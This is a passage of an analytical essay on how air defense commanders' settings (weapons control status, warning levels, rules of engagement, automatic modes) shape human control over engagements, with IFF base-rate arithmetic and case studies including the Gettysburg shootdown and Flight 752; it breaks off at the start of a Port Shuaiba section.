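# Weapons Control Status, Rules of Engagement and Automatic Modes: How Commanders' Settings Change Human Control of Air Defenses

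## How an air defense engagement is decided, and what coupling means

Air defense crews find hostile aircraft and missiles and stop them before they reach the troops, ships or cities they threaten. Commanders choose a few settings in advance, so crews seldom judge each target from scratch. These settings are a weapons control status (hold, tight or free), which limits the aircraft crews may fire at; a warning level; rules of engagement, which direct when, where, against whom and on whose authority crews may use force; and, on automated systems, a mode that determines whether the machine waits for a person before it fires. The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense includes the first three among the tasks of preparing for an engagement.

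Suppose a crew then sees an unidentified track (the system's running record of one detected object). The aircraft is descending toward the base and has not answered a coded radio query. Under one combination of settings, the crew may not fire without evidence that the aircraft is hostile, and the system does not launch until an operator gives the command. Under another, the system fires at the same aircraft, behaving the same way, unless an operator intervenes within seconds. The officer who chose the settings may be far away and may have chosen them hours earlier with other aircraft in mind.

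Armed forces still commit fratricide, an attack on their own side, which is the mistake such a crew has to fear. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Friendly fire had brought down three F-15s earlier in the same war. The investigation of the F-16 loss is still open, so nobody outside it can yet tell what part, if any, the settings played.

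### From detection to a second shot

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how people and computers share the work in Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defense missile system. He is an engineering psychologist who followed Patriot for more than 35 years. Combined with the Army's own engagement sequence, his account gives roughly this division of labor:

| Step | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
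| Detect | Radar picks up an object | Crew watches its assigned sector |
| Track | Computer links successive positions into one track | Operators follow the track on a display |
| Classify | Software sorts the object by type | Operators can query the result |
| Identify | System sends a radio query and may apply programmed rules | Crew or headquarters adds flight plans, radio reports and other outside knowledge |
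| Decide | Computer predicts the point and time of impact and pairs the target with a launcher | Someone with authority approves fire, or lets the machine proceed |
| Launch | Launcher fires | Operator gives the command, unless the mode makes it unnecessary |
| Guide | Radar or the missile's own seeker steers it | Operator can abort some missiles in flight |
| Assess | Sensors show whether the target survived | Operator may decide on another shot |

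Classification and identification are easy to confuse. Classification establishes what an object is, such as a cruise missile, and identification establishes whose side it is on. A correct classification doesn't always show whose side an aircraft is on, because allies and enemies often fly the same aircraft. If software wrongly classifies a friendly jet as an incoming missile, the crew has little reason to ask whether it is a friend. Software mislabeled a British Tornado this way in 2003, and a Patriot unit shot it down.

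The evidence used to identify aircraft varies widely in quality. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American doctrine for all services, the best evidence is positive: a valid reply to a radio query, a visual sighting, or a radar contact that matches an authenticated position report. Without such evidence, crews can rely on procedural rules. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis ships can also run identification automatically. The Joint Chiefs note that this saves work in a crowded sky but can also lead to friendly fire or attacks on civilians. Identification may therefore happen without human involvement before anyone decides whether to fire.

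The Joint Chiefs describe a logic tree that sorts each track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. If the crew cannot identify a track as friendly, it may have to assess it further by its position, the rules of engagement and the weapons control status. Only the position is information about the aircraft, since commanders choose the other two.

Commanders also influence what happens after the first launch, because an operation plan may set the firing method in advance. In what the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the operator, gunner or system evaluates the first shot before firing another. That pause is one of the few points late in the sequence where a crew could notice that it has the wrong target. In a salvo, two missiles leave different launchers almost together, because there is no time to evaluate the first shot. The chance to intervene after launch also depends on the weapon. Patriot's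 radar may support its missile in flight, which leaves a link through which to intervene. A Stinger, a small missile that a soldier can fire from the shoulder, guides itself once launched.

### Why silence does not prove an enemy

The radio query in this sequence is IFF, identification friend or foe. An interrogator sends a coded question in the direction the radar is pointing, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the Mark XII, the American system of its day. Queries go out at 1.03 gigahertz and replies come back at 1.09. In the encrypted mode, the query carries up to 32 data pulses that show it is genuine. The transponder answers a genuine query with three pulses and ignores any other.

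A proper reply to an IFF query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because silence has many other possible causes. The aircraft may be neutral, or belong to an ally without compatible equipment. Its transponder may be broken or hold the wrong code, or an enemy may be jamming the signal. Some friendly pilots also stay silent on purpose. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they had switched off their transponders on entering enemy airspace, for fear that responding to a query would give them away. Newer equipment is more secure but has the same basic limit. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes the purpose of the later Mode 5 system as identifying friendly platforms "equipped with an IFF transponder."

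A missing IFF reply is also weak evidence about an aircraft when the operators' own equipment is faulty. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. IFF had been breaking down for weeks, and the strike group had left the failures largely unaddressed, according to the Navy investigation reported in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The watch in the ship's combat information center had changed while the jets were flying home, and the new operators did not know that the cruiser's own IFF was malfunctioning, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

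How strongly a missing reply to an identification query suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft in the area. In a hypothetical case with 190 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft, suppose that one friendly aircraft in ten fails to reply and that no hostile aircraft ever does. Of the 29 aircraft that don't reply, 19 are friendly, so a crew that fires based only on a missing reply will be wrong about two times in three. With 100 friendly and 100 hostile aircraft and the same equipment, 10 of the 110 that don't reply are friendly, and the crew will be wrong one time in eleven. The Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that where the United States dominates the air, a missing reply will probably not justify firing.

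Rules of engagement set what defenders presume about an aircraft they cannot identify. The Office compared two cases in its companion chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993). An aircraft carrier is a single target of enormous value, so during hostilities Navy fighters treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least not threatening. NATO's defense of central Europe had several layers, and an intruder that slipped past one would meet the next, so defenders could presume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence against it. Both rules are reasonable, but they would lead defenders to treat the same silent aircraft in opposite ways.

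### Human checks, opt-in and opt-out

A human check is a point at which a person can prevent a wrong engagement. The Office of Technology Assessment described fratricide as a chain of errors that correct information could break at any link. It also found that very few incidents came from mechanical failure alone, and that nearly all involved deliberate but mistaken human decisions. That review predates the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, so it may understate what automation contributes. Its findings are still a reason not to count every person as a safeguard, since a second officer who sees the same false picture will probably approve the same bad shot. To work as a check, a person needs information that could reveal the error, time to think about it and a control that stops the missile.

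Time is often the scarcest of the three. The Office reported that in air defense training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made identification errors most often. A crew with a Vulcan gun could not engage a jet until it was almost overhead, and by then the choice felt like "us-or-them." Gunners who had just come under simulated attack were also much more likely to call the next aircraft hostile.

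A check can be opt-in, where nothing fires unless someone approves, or opt-out, where the engagement goes ahead unless someone stops it. Patriot has both. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode the operator must authorize the engagement, while in automatic mode the system proceeds unless the operator halts it. The option to abort a missile in flight is another opt-out check, but the operator has even less time to use it. If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, confused or cut off, an opt-in check lets the target through, whereas with an opt-out check the missile is launched or stays on course.

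An opt-out check can also exist in policy without giving operators much real control. Hawley found few "decision leverage points" in Patriot's automatic mode, where operators could influence the engagement logic as it ran. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the official policy on human control. Opt-in checks can also weaken if operators approve everything the computer proposes, but someone still has to act before a missile launches.

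More checks are not always better. The Office of Technology Assessment sketched a curve on which stricter precautions reduce losses from friendly fire but increase losses from enemies who get through, with total losses lowest somewhere between the extremes. The curve is based on reasoning, not data, but it explains why a commander under heavy attack might knowingly give up a check.

### Coupling and complexity

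The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a vocabulary for such losses of time and choice after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His central term, coupling, comes from mechanics. *When accidents are normal* quotes a definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items." Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999) lists the features of a tightly coupled process, and each has a counterpart in air defense.

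Such a process cannot wait for someone to attend to it, and an attacking missile keeps coming while the crew confers. Its steps follow a fixed order, with only one way to reach the goal. It has little slack in supplies, equipment or people; a battery has a limited number of interceptors ready to fire. Its buffers and substitutes are mostly those its designers built in, because there is no time to improvise. The Gettysburg lost some of these as well. Link 16, the data network connecting the ships and jets, might have helped make up for the faulty IFF, but Air Force Times reports that it had noticeably degraded over the same weeks.

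Interactive complexity, a separate property from coupling, means that parts affect one another outside the expected sequence, in ways that operators cannot see or do not immediately understand. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes a dam as tightly coupled but not complex, because a failure there is easy to understand and impossible to contain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since surprises are common but somebody can usually find another teacher or reverse a decision. Complexity produces unexpected combinations of failures, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought that systems with both properties would eventually have accidents that no amount of care could prevent. He called these accidents "normal," meaning inherent in the system, however rare.

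The idea of coupling is useful even without that prediction. Perrow (2012) writes in *Getting to Catastrophe* that a normal accident happens although everyone tries hard to be safe, and he excludes disasters that came from ignored warnings or bad management. The Gettysburg shootdown hardly qualifies by that standard, since the Navy judged it preventable. Investigators can still use the idea of coupling to ask how much time and slack the crew had.

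Perrow treated coupling largely as a property of the system, which leaves open whether a commander can change it. He wrote that interactions in tightly coupled systems "cannot be temporarily altered," and the loosening he did describe was slow. In his example, air traffic control became safer as better technology and organization allowed separation rules and narrow routes. He also wrote of a system that is "suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized," but there the people involved suddenly learn of links that already existed.

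Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give some reason to think that coupling can change faster. They criticize Perrow as too pessimistic, arguing that engineers can often decouple a system rather than rely on adding backups. In one of their examples, an aircraft carrier's crew can delay or divert flights in peacetime, which adds slack. In war, speed and other military goals compete with safety, even though the ship and equipment are the same. They argue from cases and found no statistics comparing carrier accident rates in peace and war.

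The further hypothesis for air defense is that a commander can tighten or loosen the coupling between a track and a launch within minutes by changing a setting, without changing the hardware. A defender of Perrow could reply that the fast path was always part of the design and that the setting only selects it. That is a fair point for a safety engineer, because a system that anyone can switch to automatic fire needs safeguards fit for automatic fire. But the path in use that day is what matters to the crew and the approaching pilot. It can be described by the seconds remaining before launch, the number of human checks left, and whether each check is opt-in or opt-out.

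Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for people to take part directly in each step. Against those targets, the speed of the attack therefore accounts for much of the coupling, whatever settings the commander chooses. An aircraft usually leaves more time, so a setting can make more of a difference.

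## Weapons hold, tight and free

Of the settings a commander can choose, the weapons control status matters most to an aircraft that nobody has identified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as a control measure that establishes when fighters and surface weapons, small arms included, may engage threats. There are three statuses:

- Weapons hold, the most restrictive: "Units may only fire in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority."
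- Weapons tight, the normal setting: units may fire only at targets "identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE."
- Weapons free, the least restrictive: units may engage "any target not positively identified as friendly in accordance with current ROE."

ROE stands for rules of engagement. This wording dates from 2017 and appears almost unchanged in the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022). The Joint Chiefs reissued their publication in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

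Once a crew has labeled a track, the definitions answer the question of whether it may fire:

| Track | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | No | No | No |
| Unknown | Only in self-defense or on a higher commander's order | Only in self-defense or on a higher commander's order | Yes |
| Hostile | Only in self-defense or on a higher commander's order | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" means only that the status permits the shot. The crew may also need approval from whoever holds engagement authority, the power to order or permit fire at a particular target. According to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, senior commanders can order or stop fire at a single target regardless of the status.

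The change from hold to tight affects only hostile tracks. On hold, a crew that has identified an enemy bomber must wait for an order to fire unless the bomber threatens the crew's own unit. On tight, the crew can fire without waiting for an order if it also holds engagement authority. Someone still has to find evidence that the aircraft is an enemy.

The change from tight to free affects only unknown tracks, which the crew may fire on under free but not under tight. For example, a friendly jet whose transponder has failed may appear as an unknown track. Under tight, the crew may not fire on it without evidence that it is hostile. Changing to free gives the crew no new information about the jet, but allows it to fire because it has no evidence that the jet is friendly.

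### Differences in wording

Weapons free permits a crew to fire, but the crew can still decide to wait. The Joint Chiefs make this clear with the word "may." The U.S. Army's techniques manual is less clear because its entries for tight and free both begin with "Engage," as an order would, although the entry for free ends with "may be engaged." A soldier who learned the rule from that entry could mistake weapons free for a duty to fire at everything unidentified.

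The definition of weapons free also fits neutral aircraft badly. Read literally, it would allow a crew to fire at an airliner they had positively identified as coming from a country outside the war, because the airliner is neutral, not friendly. The rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict protect the airliner, and the U.S. Army's 2022 manual adds the law of armed conflict to the definition in square brackets. The addition matters wherever airways stay open during a war. According to the Joint Chiefs, civilian aircraft, even an adversary's, may use international air corridors until the responsible authority closes them.

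"Hostile" has more than one meaning too. ALSSA, a joint center run by the US services, writes their common procedures. In its *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), "hostile" on the radio means an enemy that the theater's rules of engagement clear a pilot to shoot. "Bandit" means a positively identified enemy, with no authority to shoot. ALSSA warns against confusing the radio term "hostile" with the same word in data-link identification. A missile crew that sees "hostile" on a screen may not have the clearance to fire that a pilot has on hearing it.

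ALSSA describes its *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) as not synonymous with NATO's brevity list, APP-7, and marks its "hostile" as a term that APP-7 lacks. According to Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*, a weak source for alliance doctrine, NATO calls the setting a "weapon control order" and defines tight and free much as the Americans do. The article describes hold as allowing fire when under attack or in response to a formal order. If that paraphrase is accurate, NATO's exception is narrower than the American one, which also covers the threat of an attack.

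### Who sets the status, and for which targets

The area air defense commander sets the status for the whole joint force. This role normally goes to the commander who has most of the air defense capability and the communications to direct it. The area commander can delegate the power to set the status to subordinates, such as region and sector commanders. On Army staffs, air defense officers typically set or recommend separate statuses for airplanes, helicopters, missiles and drones. The status also binds units that have no air defense specialists, such as an infantry company that might fire its machine guns at a helicopter.

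A status applies to a particular area and time, and several can be in force at once. A battery might be free against ballistic missiles, tight against airplanes and on hold against helicopters, because the only helicopters nearby belong to its own army. In an example from the Joint Chiefs, a commander creates a weapons free zone around key government infrastructure while the surrounding airspace stays on tight or hold.

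Setting a separate status for each type of target lets commanders be strict about types that could include friendly aircraft and more permissive about the rest. But a crew must then classify an object before it knows which status applies. In 2003, software misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile. Where missiles and aircraft have separate statuses, such an error also puts the jet under the wrong rule, probably a more permissive one.

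Pilots often receive the status along with other information. In a sample radio call from ALSSA, a controller reports a new direction of threat, warning level red and weapons control status tight. Red means that an attack is imminent or under way, so a commander may keep the normal status, tight, even then. According to the U.S. Army, a unit that loses all contact with headquarters normally keeps its current rules and makes any changes already scheduled. A battery that loses contact while on free, with no change scheduled, therefore stays on free.

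### Self-defense under hold

A unit on weapons hold may still fire to defend itself. The Joint Chiefs treat self-defense as a right and an obligation of every unit commander once someone commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent. In the Army's techniques manual, this right takes precedence over all other engagement rules when a unit is under attack. The commander should try to calm the situation if time allows, and should use no more force than a decisive response requires.

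The self-defense exception has a practical justification as well as a legal one. A battery that had to ask permission to fire while an aircraft was bombing it could lose its radar and launchers before the answer came, leaving it unable to protect anyone. Its crew may also see the attack seconds before headquarters does.

But the exception also means that friendly fire can happen even under weapons hold, the strictest status. The crew has to judge an aircraft's intent, and a damaged friendly jet returning low, fast and silent can look very much like an attacker. The crew makes this judgment when it is most afraid and, as the training data on gunners suggest, most inclined to see an enemy. Weapons hold prevents most situations in which a crew could shoot down a friendly aircraft, but probably not the most dangerous one, when the crew believes it is under attack.

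It is also unclear how far self-defense extends beyond the unit. The Joint Chiefs include other US forces in the vicinity and anyone else named in the rules for the mission. The US Air Force says only that firing in self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others," and crews have to check their special instructions. A battery guarding a city could therefore have clear authority to save its own launchers but need an order to stop a bomber heading for the city, in which case weapons hold would mainly put the people it is there to protect at risk.

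The Joint Chiefs note that under weapons tight and weapons free, a unit may normally engage any missile that directly threatens it, "friend or foe." This is an exception to the "no" for friendly tracks in the table. Air defenders have reason to want it because allied aircraft attack enemy radars with missiles that home in on radar signals, and the Joint Chiefs report that intense operations against enemy air defenses have led to mistaken attacks on friendly forces.

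### How likely an unknown track is to be hostile

The mix of friendly and hostile traffic affects how much a missing IFF reply proves, and it matters just as much for the choice between tight and free. The table shows the share of unknowns that are hostile in two illustrative cases. The traffic figures for the crowded sky come from the 2003 war in Iraq, but the percentages are assumptions, and the drone raid is invented.

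| | Crowded sky | Drone raid |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 50 |
| Hostile objects | 9 | 300 |
| Friendly flights that appear unknown (1 percent) | 410 | 0.5 |
| Hostile objects that appear unknown (all) | 9 | 300 |
| Chance that an unknown track is hostile | About 2 percent | About 99.8 percent |

In the crowded sky, a force that fired at every unknown track would shoot at about 46 friendly aircraft for each attacker and need at least 419 interceptors to engage the nine attackers. Better equipment would help, but an unknown track would be as likely to be hostile as friendly only if no more than 9 of the 41,000 friendly flights, or about one in 4,600, appeared unknown.

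Tight greatly reduces the danger to friendly aircraft in the crowded sky, because it puts at risk only those the crew mistakes for hostile, not those that merely fail to identify themselves. If crews make this mistake with 0.01 percent of friendly flights, about 4 aircraft are exposed to fire, compared with more than 400 under free.

Four friendly tracks wrongly labeled hostile is still a troubling number next to nine attackers. If crews gather enough further evidence to identify eight of the nine as hostile, they may then fire at about 12 tracks, a third of which are friendly. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, the label "hostile" is rather unreliable even with an error rate of one in ten thousand.

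The misreading rate also depends on what counts as evidence. The U.S. Army lets commanders base their criteria for a hostile track on speed, altitude and heading within a given volume of airspace. The Joint Chiefs describe another method, formation assessment, in which operators apply one aircraft's identity to the others flying with it. They call this "guilt by association" and acknowledge that it increases the risk of friendly fire. If loose criteria raised the misreading rate to 0.1 percent, the same weapons tight status would expose 41 friendly aircraft instead of 4.

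The 99.8 percent figure for the drone raid is fragile in a different way, because it assumes that friendly aircraft fail to identify themselves rarely and independently of one another. On the Gettysburg, the fault was in the ship's own IFF equipment, which can make every friendly aircraft look silent at once. If all 50 friendly flights were unknown, an unknown track would still be hostile 86 percent of the time, but the number of friendly flights at risk would have risen a hundredfold, from half a flight to 50.

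Friendly drones lower the figure further. Many small drones in American and allied service have no IFF and look similar or identical to the enemy's, according to the Joint Chiefs. If 100 of them were flying during the raid and all appeared unknown, the chance that an unknown track was hostile would fall to about 75 percent. Losing a small drone is much less serious than losing a pilot, so a commander might accept those odds, though the crew would still be firing about a quarter of its shots at its own side.

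Zones and separate statuses for different targets are useful because the odds that an unknown track is hostile vary by location and type of target. Suppose that five of the nine attackers in the crowded sky are heading for a closed zone around a capital, and that only 40 friendly flights stray into it. If 1 percent of those 40 appear unknown, an unknown track in the zone is hostile about 93 percent of the time. Weapons free may be reasonable there, even though it would be reckless a few miles away.

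However, strays are more likely than other flights to appear unknown, because battle damage or a dead radio makes an aircraft more likely both to wander off its route and to be silent. If half of the 40 strays appear unknown, the chance that an unknown track is hostile drops to 20 percent. The Joint Chiefs want airspace plans to include procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves. A weapons free zone is hard to justify without those procedures.

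Ballistic missiles are the easier case because their flight profile differs from that of friendly aircraft. A permissive status against them therefore endangers few pilots, as long as the classification is right.

### When each status is defensible

The odds alone don't settle the choice, because an attacker that gets through and a friendly aircraft shot down by mistake may do very different amounts of harm. Let *h* be the number of attackers that crews cannot identify in time and *f* the number of friendly flights that remain unknown. Let *L* be the harm from one attacker that gets through, and *C* the harm from shooting down one friendly aircraft. If crews fire at every unknown track and hit friends and enemies equally often, free is better than tight when

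*h* × *L* > *f* × *C*.

If crews have identified eight of the nine attackers in the crowded sky, tight stops them from firing at the ninth. Free would let them shoot at that attacker, but also at 410 friendly flights. It would be the better choice only if one attacker could do more than 410 times as much harm as the loss of a friendly aircraft. An ordinary warhead is unlikely to do that much harm, but a nuclear one aimed at a city could. Real crews would hold their fire at some unknown tracks even on free, so 410 is an upper limit.

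For the drone raid, suppose that crews identify 270 of the 300 drones as hostile in time. Under tight, the other 30 would get through unless they threatened the crews' own units. Under free, crews could fire at those 30 but would expose half a friendly flight on average, so free is better if one drone does more than a sixtieth of the harm of a mistaken shootdown. For most military flights, a drone would easily exceed that threshold. If the friendly flights are transports with 180 people aboard, though, each drone that got through would have to kill more than three people on average for free to be the better choice, and a drone that hits a fuel tank may kill nobody. A commander with airliners or troop transports in the area therefore has grounds to stay on tight or to clear the airspace first, even when 98 percent of the remaining unknown tracks are hostile.

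Caution can also harm people, and *L* represents that harm in the comparison. The Joint Chiefs write that against many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, it may be necessary to rely on less certain identification and accept more friendly fire so that fewer "leakers" reach their targets. They also write that low-flying cruise missiles may justify letting fighters and ground-based missiles engage in the same airspace despite the risk to friendly aircraft. The harm from leakers is harder to predict than the harm from friendly fire, since a commander knows which friendly aircraft are flying but can only estimate what an attacker would hit.

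Weapons free is therefore easiest to justify when attackers are numerous or very destructive, and either commanders have kept friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area or the targets are of a type that friendly forces don't fly. Weapons tight suits mixed traffic if crews have a realistic chance of identifying attackers before they arrive. Otherwise, it can come close to weapons hold in practice, because most of the attackers remain unidentified.

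Hold makes sense when a mistaken shot would do more harm than a late one, as when a country is on the edge of war and shooting down a single aircraft could start the fighting. The Joint Chiefs cite the danger of inadvertent escalation as a reason to keep engagement authority with senior commanders, and the same reasoning applies to hold. Hold works best if those commanders know more about the situation than the crew does and have enough time to use what they know. They may have neither advantage when a fast attack is aimed at something other than the battery itself, and the crew would then have to let the attack through.

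The right choice can also change quickly. Suppose the drone raid ends with three drones still in the air, and 2,000 friendly flights resume. If 1 percent of those flights appear unknown, the unknown tracks are 20 friendly aircraft and three drones, so only about 13 percent are hostile. A battery still on free is still permitted to fire at unknown tracks, even though most of them are now friendly.

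## Air defense warnings and readiness levels

Commanders declare an air defense warning to tell their forces how likely an attack is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define three levels. White means that an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress.

The area air defense commander sets the baseline warning level for the joint force. Region and sector commanders may declare a higher level for their own areas but not a lower one. The level for ballistic missiles may differ from the level for aircraft and cruise missiles, so a region can be at red for one and white for the other at the same time.

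*Establish Air Attack Warning System*, an undated US Army training text, bases the warning levels on where aircraft are. Yellow means that "hostile or unknown" aircraft are heading toward the area. Red means that hostile aircraft are inside it, or close by and likely to enter. Under this definition, a friendly jet with a broken transponder could alone raise the level to yellow. If a crew then treated the yellow warning as further evidence that the jet was hostile, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

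A warning may also be issued without a track. The Joint Chiefs write that planners can estimate the likelihood and timing of an attack from the enemy's expected plans and weapons, and that a spike in jamming or cyberattacks may signal that one is coming.

### Theater-wide and local warnings

A theater-wide warning can cover several countries, which makes it a poor guide to what is about to happen at one base. The Joint Chiefs therefore let local commanders declare warnings of their own. The *Establish Air Attack Warning System* text lists three:

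| Local warning | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dynamite | Aircraft are attacking or inbound, and the unit must respond at once |
| Lookout | Aircraft are nearby but not threatening, or inbound with time left to react |
| Snowman | No aircraft poses a threat at the moment |

Local warnings require set reactions, which each unit's commander writes into its standing procedures. A change in the theater-wide warning, however, "should not automatically prescribe a specific action," according to the Joint Chiefs. They list what a commander should consider changing in response, including weapons readiness, alert posture, engagement criteria, unit positions and the weapons control status.

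The two kinds of warning can differ without either being wrong. If missiles are falling on an airfield 300 miles away, the theater may be at red while a supply depot is at Snowman. The depot's commander cannot lower the theater's level but can tell the soldiers there that nothing is heading for them.

### Why a warning gives no permission to fire

The Joint Chiefs' doctrine treats the warning and the weapons control status as separate tools. A third tool, the fire control order, applies to a designated target and includes orders such as "engage" and "hold fire." The status is only one of the things a commander considers when the warning changes, so a red warning can coexist with weapons hold, and a white warning with weapons free. A country expecting missiles from a neighbor might declare a red warning but keep its batteries at weapons hold against aircraft, because every aircraft in the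 air is its own or an airliner. A closed zone around a capital might stay at weapons free for months under a white warning.

Keeping air defense warnings separate from weapons control status is sensible because warnings also go to mechanics, clerks and dockworkers, who have no missiles and need only to know when to take cover. A false warning may interrupt their work for an hour, while a false identification followed by a launch can kill everyone on an aircraft, so commanders should be willing to warn on much weaker evidence than they would accept for firing. If a red warning automatically loosened the weapons control status, they would have to choose between warning people late and shooting on weak evidence.

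### How a warning still changes an engagement

An air defense warning does not authorize any action, but it often leads commanders to raise readiness. The Joint Chiefs define a weapons readiness state by how many weapons can be launched and within how many minutes. Planners usually measure a radar's readiness by the minutes until it can transmit, since interference or the host country's rules may keep radars switched off before a war.

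These changes follow written procedures. *Operational readiness*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes a Patriot battery going through one such change in an exercise. Evaluators arrived in the morning, the battery received a tactical order to move to an alert state, and a "hot crew" drove out to the launchers.

Readiness affects how much time defenders have to decide. For example, if a cruise missile appears on radar 40 kilometers away, flying at 250 meters per second, it will arrive in 160 seconds. If the defenders must launch at least 40 seconds before it arrives, they have 120 seconds to decide.

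| Time needed to ready the launcher | Earliest possible shot | Latest useful shot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Too late | 120 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 120 seconds |
| None | Almost at once | 120 seconds |

Higher readiness doesn't reduce the time the crew has to judge the track, because the deadline is the same in every row, but it does remove a delay before launch. When the launcher needs 90 seconds, a crew that decides too early must still wait, and meanwhile a pilot may answer the radio or headquarters may recognize the flight. The delay can therefore work as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. In terms of coupling, a ready launcher allows a track to lead to a launch faster but doesn't force a launch.

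Readiness can also improve identification. A radar that is already transmitting may detect an aircraft taking off from a civilian airport, whereas one switched on a minute ago shows only a fast object approaching.

The Joint Chiefs warn that crews and systems cannot stay at high alert indefinitely, and that some should be resting or undergoing maintenance unless the force is fighting or moving. A commander who keeps everyone at the highest readiness level through a long crisis may have tired crews when an attack comes.

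Warnings lead operators to expect attackers. Doctrine partly intends this, since the Joint Chiefs describe tactical warnings as alerting commanders, automated weapon systems and sometimes civil authorities "to anticipate the attack." It is also reasonable for operators to adjust their judgment somewhat, because the same silent track is more likely to be hostile when more attackers are flying. But operators cannot determine from a warning level how much to adjust. An operator who has heard all night that missiles are coming may give too little weight to evidence about a particular track, such as a steady climb away from an airport.

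There is little direct evidence for this effect. The gunners described by the Office of Technology Assessment were quicker to call an aircraft hostile after a simulated attack, but this does not show that a warning alone would have the same effect.

### Flight 752

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv at 6:12 a.m. on 8 January 2020, about an hour late, with 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran's forces were waiting for the United States to strike back. Minutes after takeoff, a Revolutionary Guards unit fired two missiles at the airliner, killing everyone aboard.

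Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said three days later that air defenses had been at their highest readiness and that units had received several warnings from the defense network that cruise missiles were on their way. The alert therefore left the unit near Tehran with missiles ready to launch and a specific reason to expect a target.

The unit was operating a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. According to the March 2021 final report by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north, so the directions it showed were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit, coming from the airport, but on the display it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

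The misalignment explains why the track seemed to come from the wrong place, but not why the operator mistook an airliner for a cruise missile, because rotating the display doesn't change the target's height or speed. The Boeing 737 was climbing through about 8,000 feet, while cruise missiles usually stay low to avoid radar. Iran's civil aviation authority acknowledged in July 2020 that the operator could have recognized an airliner even with the wrong direction on the screen. Expecting a cruise missile could plausibly explain the mistake, but nobody outside Iran has been able to question the operator.

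The operator then tried to report the target to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. Hajizadeh said that communications may have been jammed or busy, and that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Under the unit's rules, an operator who could not reach the center and had no order to fire was not allowed to fire. The operator fired anyway, and fired again about 30 seconds later after seeing the target continue on its path.

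On paper, the unit still had an opt-in check under the raised alert. But the operator could launch without approval, so the check depended on the operator obeying the rule when waiting seemed most dangerous. The operator could also have reconsidered between the two shots, but seems to have used the pause to see whether the target was still flying rather than to ask again what it was.

Iran had also left its civil airspace open. The US aviation regulator had barred American airlines from it about two and a half hours before Flight 752 took off, but other airliners were still leaving Tehran that morning. The Iranian investigators reported that controllers had to coordinate departures with the military before letting crews start their engines, so the defense network could in principle have had information about Flight 752. That information could protect the aircraft only if it reached the vehicle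 that was ready to fire, and it evidently did not.

In June 2021, a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government concluded, like the Iranian investigators, that a mistaken operator had caused the shootdown. It found no evidence that senior officials had ordered or planned it. The two accounts differ mainly over responsibility. The Iranian board described an unanticipated error in identifying a threat that defeated the precautions in place. The Canadian team put much more of the blame on the civil and military authorities who had kept the airspace open, failed to warn airlines and supervised the missile unit poorly. It considered Iran's account misleading.

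Both accounts have weaknesses. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, after denying for three days that a missile had hit the plane. The Canadian team could not examine the missile system or interview its crew. In May 2021, an Ontario court went further than either account and found the shootdown intentional, in a case that Iran did not contest.

The Canadian argument about responsibility is stronger. Misaligned equipment, failed radio calls and frightened operators are foreseeable in a force at its highest readiness, even if nobody can predict which unit will have all three. Closing the airspace would have protected airliners from any combination of these problems, and the authorities could have closed it as soon as they raised the alert.

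### Port Shuaiba

The opposite failure happened in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers and wounded dozens at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port. According to KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026), the first alarm sounded at 10 p.m. on 28 February, and the third sent the soldiers back to their bunkers at 7 the next morning.

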